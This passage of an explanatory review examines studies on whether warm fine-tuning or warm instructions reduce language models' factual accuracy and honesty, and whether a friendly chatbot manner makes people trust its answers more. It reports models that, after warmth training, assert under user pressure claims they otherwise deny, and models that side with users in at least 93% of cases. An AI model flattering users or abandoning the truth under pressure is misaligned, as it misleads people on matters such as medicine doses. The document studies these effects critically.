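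Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that training on warm replies should be compared with training on the same replies in their original tone. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and made three versions: one with ChatGPT's original replies, one with every reply made warm using Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions, and one with a tone that varied with the subject. They fine-tuned three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on each version. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points, on three tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

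| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medical exam questions | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Averaged over all three tests, the models' accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Both losses are close to the 7.4 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but here warmth did not add to the loss. Results for individual models varied more. On trivia, Llama and Qwen lost 4 points more with the warm replies than with the original ones, while DeepSeek lost 9 points less.

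Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model is trained on and the questions it is later given. The conversations in the collection are mostly long exchanges, many about creative writing or programming, while the tests consist of single factual questions. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make replies like those in the conversations more likely. The same parameters also store facts about medicine and history, so the adjustments can make the model worse at recalling them, and nothing in the new examples corrects this. The collection's replies also came from an early ChatGPT, so the newer models may have learned to imitate a weaker one.

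Cold training on the same kind of conversations did little harm, which is puzzling if distribution shift is so harmful. The most likely reason is that the two studies differed in scale. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues and made larger adjustments at each step. Their models also had only about eight billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were much larger, and larger models may withstand fine-tuning better. Neither team trained the same model on warm, cold and original replies, so this explanation remains untested. For now, Shi and colleagues' objection is strong for small models, but the cold control is a reasonable answer to it for larger ones.

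### Matching the training to the task

If the losses come from a mismatch between the training examples and the tests, training on examples closer to the tests should prevent them. Shi and colleagues therefore built a second training set of 4,803 examples on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and emotional support. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set was warm throughout, while the other was direct on mathematics, logic and law, firm when the user was mistaken, professional on medicine and safety, and warm only for people who wanted emotional support.

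On the three factual tests, the uniformly warm models lost an average of 0.6 points, compared with 5.9 in the earlier runs. The models that matched their tone to the subject did no better, losing 1.9 points. So a model can learn to be warm about everything with almost no loss of factual accuracy, at least on tests like these. The better match may not be the reason, because the new training set was also smaller, had replies from a better model, and included practice questions from the medical test.

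The results for honesty were different. In one test, a user asks for something like an article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax, and the testers separately check what the model says without that pressure. The model fails if it asserts under pressure what it otherwise denies. The table shows how often each model passed.

| | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
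|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

All three models scored lower after training on uniformly warm replies, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Shi and colleagues did not train a neutral-toned version on these examples, so some of the fall may come from the training itself. An effect of training alone can't explain why the models with matched tone did better, since they learned from replies to the same prompts. The test has only 125 items, so the difference for DeepSeek may be due to chance, but the other two differences are probably too large for that.

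The finding did not hold in the earlier runs on ChatGPT conversations, where the warm models in all three families were more honest than those trained on the original replies. Perhaps warmth harms honesty most when the training examples include many users who are wrong and warm replies that gently tell them so, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

They tested whether emotional users get worse answers by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions. On trivia, these sentences lowered the warm Llama model's score by 5 points and the score of the version without warmth training by 4. For DeepSeek, the warm model's score fell by 1 point and the other version's by 4. These results don't support the idea that warmth makes a model more prone to errors when users express emotion, although Ibrahim and colleagues found the extra errors mainly with sadness, and in other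 models.

Shi and colleagues did not repeat the other part of that experiment, in which users attached a false belief to a factual question. Their sycophancy test used questions about philosophy, politics and language research, which may have no right answer. Before any training, the models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time, so warmth could hardly have made them more sycophantic.

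### Telling a model to be warm

A developer can also make an assistant warm by giving it standing instructions, which avoids any damage from fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions on GPT-4o-mini and the small Llama model. The table shows average accuracy on the same three factual tests for three of those sets.

| Instructions | GPT-4o-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Be direct, with no emotional language | 76.9% | 65.2% |
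| Be warm, like the user's closest friend | 72.0% | 56.6% |
| Be warm only to emotional users, and never agree with a false claim | 78.5% | 69.4% |

The second row is the best evidence in Shi and colleagues' paper against the claim in its title. Some of GPT-4o-mini's loss may not be real, because about three quarters of it came on trivia, where a program looks for an exact match and may reject a correct answer in chatty wording. Llama lost its points on the other two tests, where it only had to choose an option. But the same instructions raised Llama's score on school mathematics from 39% to 65%, possibly because any long, detailed instructions help a weak model organise its work. So warmth is not the only reason such instructions change accuracy.

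The third row shows that a developer can limit warmth to the occasions that call for it. It doesn't show that a model can be warm and accurate in the same reply, because the instructions in that row tell the model to answer factual questions directly, so it probably wasn't warm on these tests.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried instructing three of their models to be warm. The effects were usually smaller than with fine-tuning and less consistent, but when users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

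The evidence supports a narrower claim than Ibrahim and colleagues make. Making a model warm about everything can make it less accurate or less honest, and the harm is most likely when being right means contradicting the user. The 7.4-point figure is not a reliable estimate of the effect of warmth itself, because some of it may be damage from the fine-tuning. The harm also seems avoidable, since it depends on the examples and instructions a developer chooses.

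A user also can't conclude that a friendly commercial assistant is less accurate than a curt one. The developers of the main assistants use more elaborate training, and they can test for lost accuracy before a release or undo a change afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because it had made the model too sycophantic. The woman with the toothache would learn much more from accuracy tests of the assistant she uses than from its tone.

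### Do people believe a warm assistant more readily?

Testing whether a warm manner makes answers more readily believed requires answers that differ only in style. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Half the people saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words and emojis in the middle, and a friendly offer of more help at the end. Everyone could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

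People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing (0.72 in log-odds, p = 0.03), so someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a neutral wrong answer would have a 67% chance of agreeing with a warm one.

The effect on right answers was almost the same as on wrong ones, at 0.66 (p = 0.057), which would raise a 50% chance to 66%. The paper stresses that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, and calls this even more consequential than a general rise in agreement would have been. But the two p-values fall just on either side of the usual limit for significance, and the difference between the effects is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. If warmth has an effect here, it seems to be a general increase in trust, for right and wrong answers alike. Even that is uncertain, because the effect was smaller and not significant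 when all six questions were analysed together (0.47, p = 0.077).

Yazan and colleagues detected no effect of warmth on how many questions people got right. This would be expected if half the answers were wrong and warmth raised agreement with right and wrong answers equally, because the gains and losses would roughly cancel. They would not cancel if the assistant were more accurate. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and warmth raises a user's chance of agreeing from 50% to 66% for right answers and to 67% for wrong ones. She then accepts about 14 more right answers and fewer than two more wrong ones. If she gains 10 points for each right answer she accepts and loses 10 for each wrong one, warmth clearly benefits her. If she loses 90 points for each wrong one, as in the painkiller example, warmth leaves her slightly worse off.

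The browser records show that checking was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people opened a website, consulted another AI tool or questioned the chatbot further. So if warmth made people agree more, it probably didn't do so by making them check less. It may have affected how they weighed what they found, for example when two websites disagreed and the chatbot offered a third opinion.

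People visited ordinary websites no more often when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, just as people in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened links no more often when the reply was wrong. They visited websites less often if they trusted chatbots in general, and more often if they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot. That second judgement did not help them much, because people who made it were also more likely to reject the chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong.

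Visiting ordinary websites was not linked to getting more questions right. People who used other AI tools more did get more questions right, but the same person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. The people who sought a second AI opinion may therefore have been more careful or more skilled.

These records have limits. Many people left the study when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew it was recording them, which may have made them check more than usual. The researchers also chose questions on which websites disagree, so a quick search often didn't settle them. A question about a well-documented medicine would usually be easier to check.

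### When the neutral assistant persuaded more

A second experiment from the same team found the opposite effect. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about an imaginary city that needed flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and gave their decision and rating again.

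The assistant used the same arguments with everyone but varied its style. With some people it was warm, adding greetings, praise and emojis. With others it tailored its explanations to their job or hobbies. A third group got both, and a fourth got a plain version with neither. The plain version lowered confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the drop about 7 points smaller. Together they made it only 3.6 points smaller, a difference that may be due to chance.

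Neither change had a detectable effect on decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Warmth also didn't increase people's trust in the assistant, although they noticed that it was warmer.

The imaginary budget had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone was misled. It was also hard to change only the style of a reply. The warm and tailored replies were easier to read, and the tailored ones were about 21 words longer. When the researchers allowed for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant. But length and readability changed together with style, so this doesn't prove that either of them caused the drop in persuasion.

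### The effect of a polite opening

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report nine studies with 450 people and claim the largest effect of a friendly manner. According to the abstract, polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" make people see a model as more competent and therefore rely on it 30% more, which would be a very large effect for such a short phrase.

The preprint *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, with 50 people each, that support a different conclusion. Participants played a trivia game with two AI agents. They saw a question and the start of an agent's reply, such as "I believe it's", but never the answer. They could then rely on the agent or choose to look the answer up later. Relying on the agent gained a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, while looking the answer up scored nothing. The agents were identical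 except that one began half its replies with a greeting.

Greetings raised people's ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance the most, by 2.9%. The 30% figure comes from a different comparison, in which people who found the greeting agent more competent relied on it much more than people who found it less competent.

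That comparison can't show that the greeting caused the extra reliance. Participants rated the agents after playing, so someone who had decided to rely on an agent may have rated it competent for that reason. If a greeting made one person in ten see an agent as more competent, and each of those people relied on it 30 points more, average reliance would rise by only 3 points. On the preprint's figures, the greeting itself had a real but small effect.

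Hiding the answers made it easier to isolate the effect of manner, but it also removed the content people would normally judge. Someone who reads "I'm happy to help! The limit is 6 grams" can compare the figure with what she remembers from the packet. Participants in the game had only the agent's tone and how sure it sounded.

### What could reconcile these results

One explanation is that manner affects belief mainly by changing how competent an assistant seems. When Zhou and colleagues analysed ratings of warmth, competence and human-likeness together, competence was by far the best predictor of reliance. A greeting may make a trivia agent seem more capable, while emojis in a discussion of flood risk may make an assistant seem less serious. Yazan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their budget experiment and add that praise may have made people suspect the assistant was trying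 to persuade them, but they did not test either idea.

People can also like an assistant more without following it more. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's response and could then change their answers. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less they changed their answers. In another experiment, people again preferred the humanlike agent but listened more to the robotic one. Georgia Tech attributes this to automation bias, here meaning a tendency to see machines as more objective than people. If that is right, a very human manner could make people less likely to follow an assistant because it seems less like a machine.

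The warm and neutral versions also differed only modestly, because people already find ordinary chatbots fairly warm. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the neutral version's warmth at 4.8 in the search experiment and 4.5 in the budget experiment. Adding a greeting and a few emojis to that style may have little effect, and a cold assistant might have produced a larger difference.

The experiments also measured different responses: whether people agreed with an answer to a quiz question, lost confidence in a group of experts, or chose to look something up. Warmth could affect one of these without affecting the others. All the experiments used surface signs of warmth. None tested empathy that responds to what a frightened or lonely person has said, though a warm manner may have the most influence there.

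The simplest explanation is that warmth has a small average effect and the differences between results are partly noise. The estimate from the search experiment is barely significant, the greetings hardly changed reliance, and the budget experiment found no effect on decisions. These results also fit a weak effect that can raise or lower trust, depending on what the manner suggests about the source. The influence of fluency and length is better established. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people were more confident in longer explanations, although these were no more accurate.

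### When both effects occur together

No experiment has yet measured what people believe after talking to a model that became less accurate when it was made warmer. Some arithmetic can show how lower accuracy and greater agreement would combine. Suppose an ordinary assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a user believes 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that warmth lowers its accuracy by 7.4 points, the average Ibrahim and colleagues found, and raises the user's agreement by as much as in the search experiment.

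| | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary manner | 72 | 8 |
| Warmth affects only belief | 80 | 9 |
| Warmth affects only accuracy | 66 | 14 |
| Warmth affects both | 73 | 16 |

In the last row, she believes about as many right answers as before and twice as many wrong ones. Most of the harm comes from the loss of accuracy. The extra trust on its own would lead her to believe eight more right answers and one more wrong one, which is better for her overall unless the wrong one is about something like a maximum dose. Both assumptions are at the high end of what the evidence supports, so the real changes may be much smaller.

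The averages also don't show the case that should worry her most. If she tells the assistant that she feels awful and thinks the limit is 6 grams, both statements make a warm model more likely to answer wrongly, and she is likely to accept the wrong answer because she already believes it. To guard against this, she should ask her question before saying what she thinks or how she feels, but still include medical facts such as her other medicines. Asking the assistant to stop using emojis would probably help her much less.
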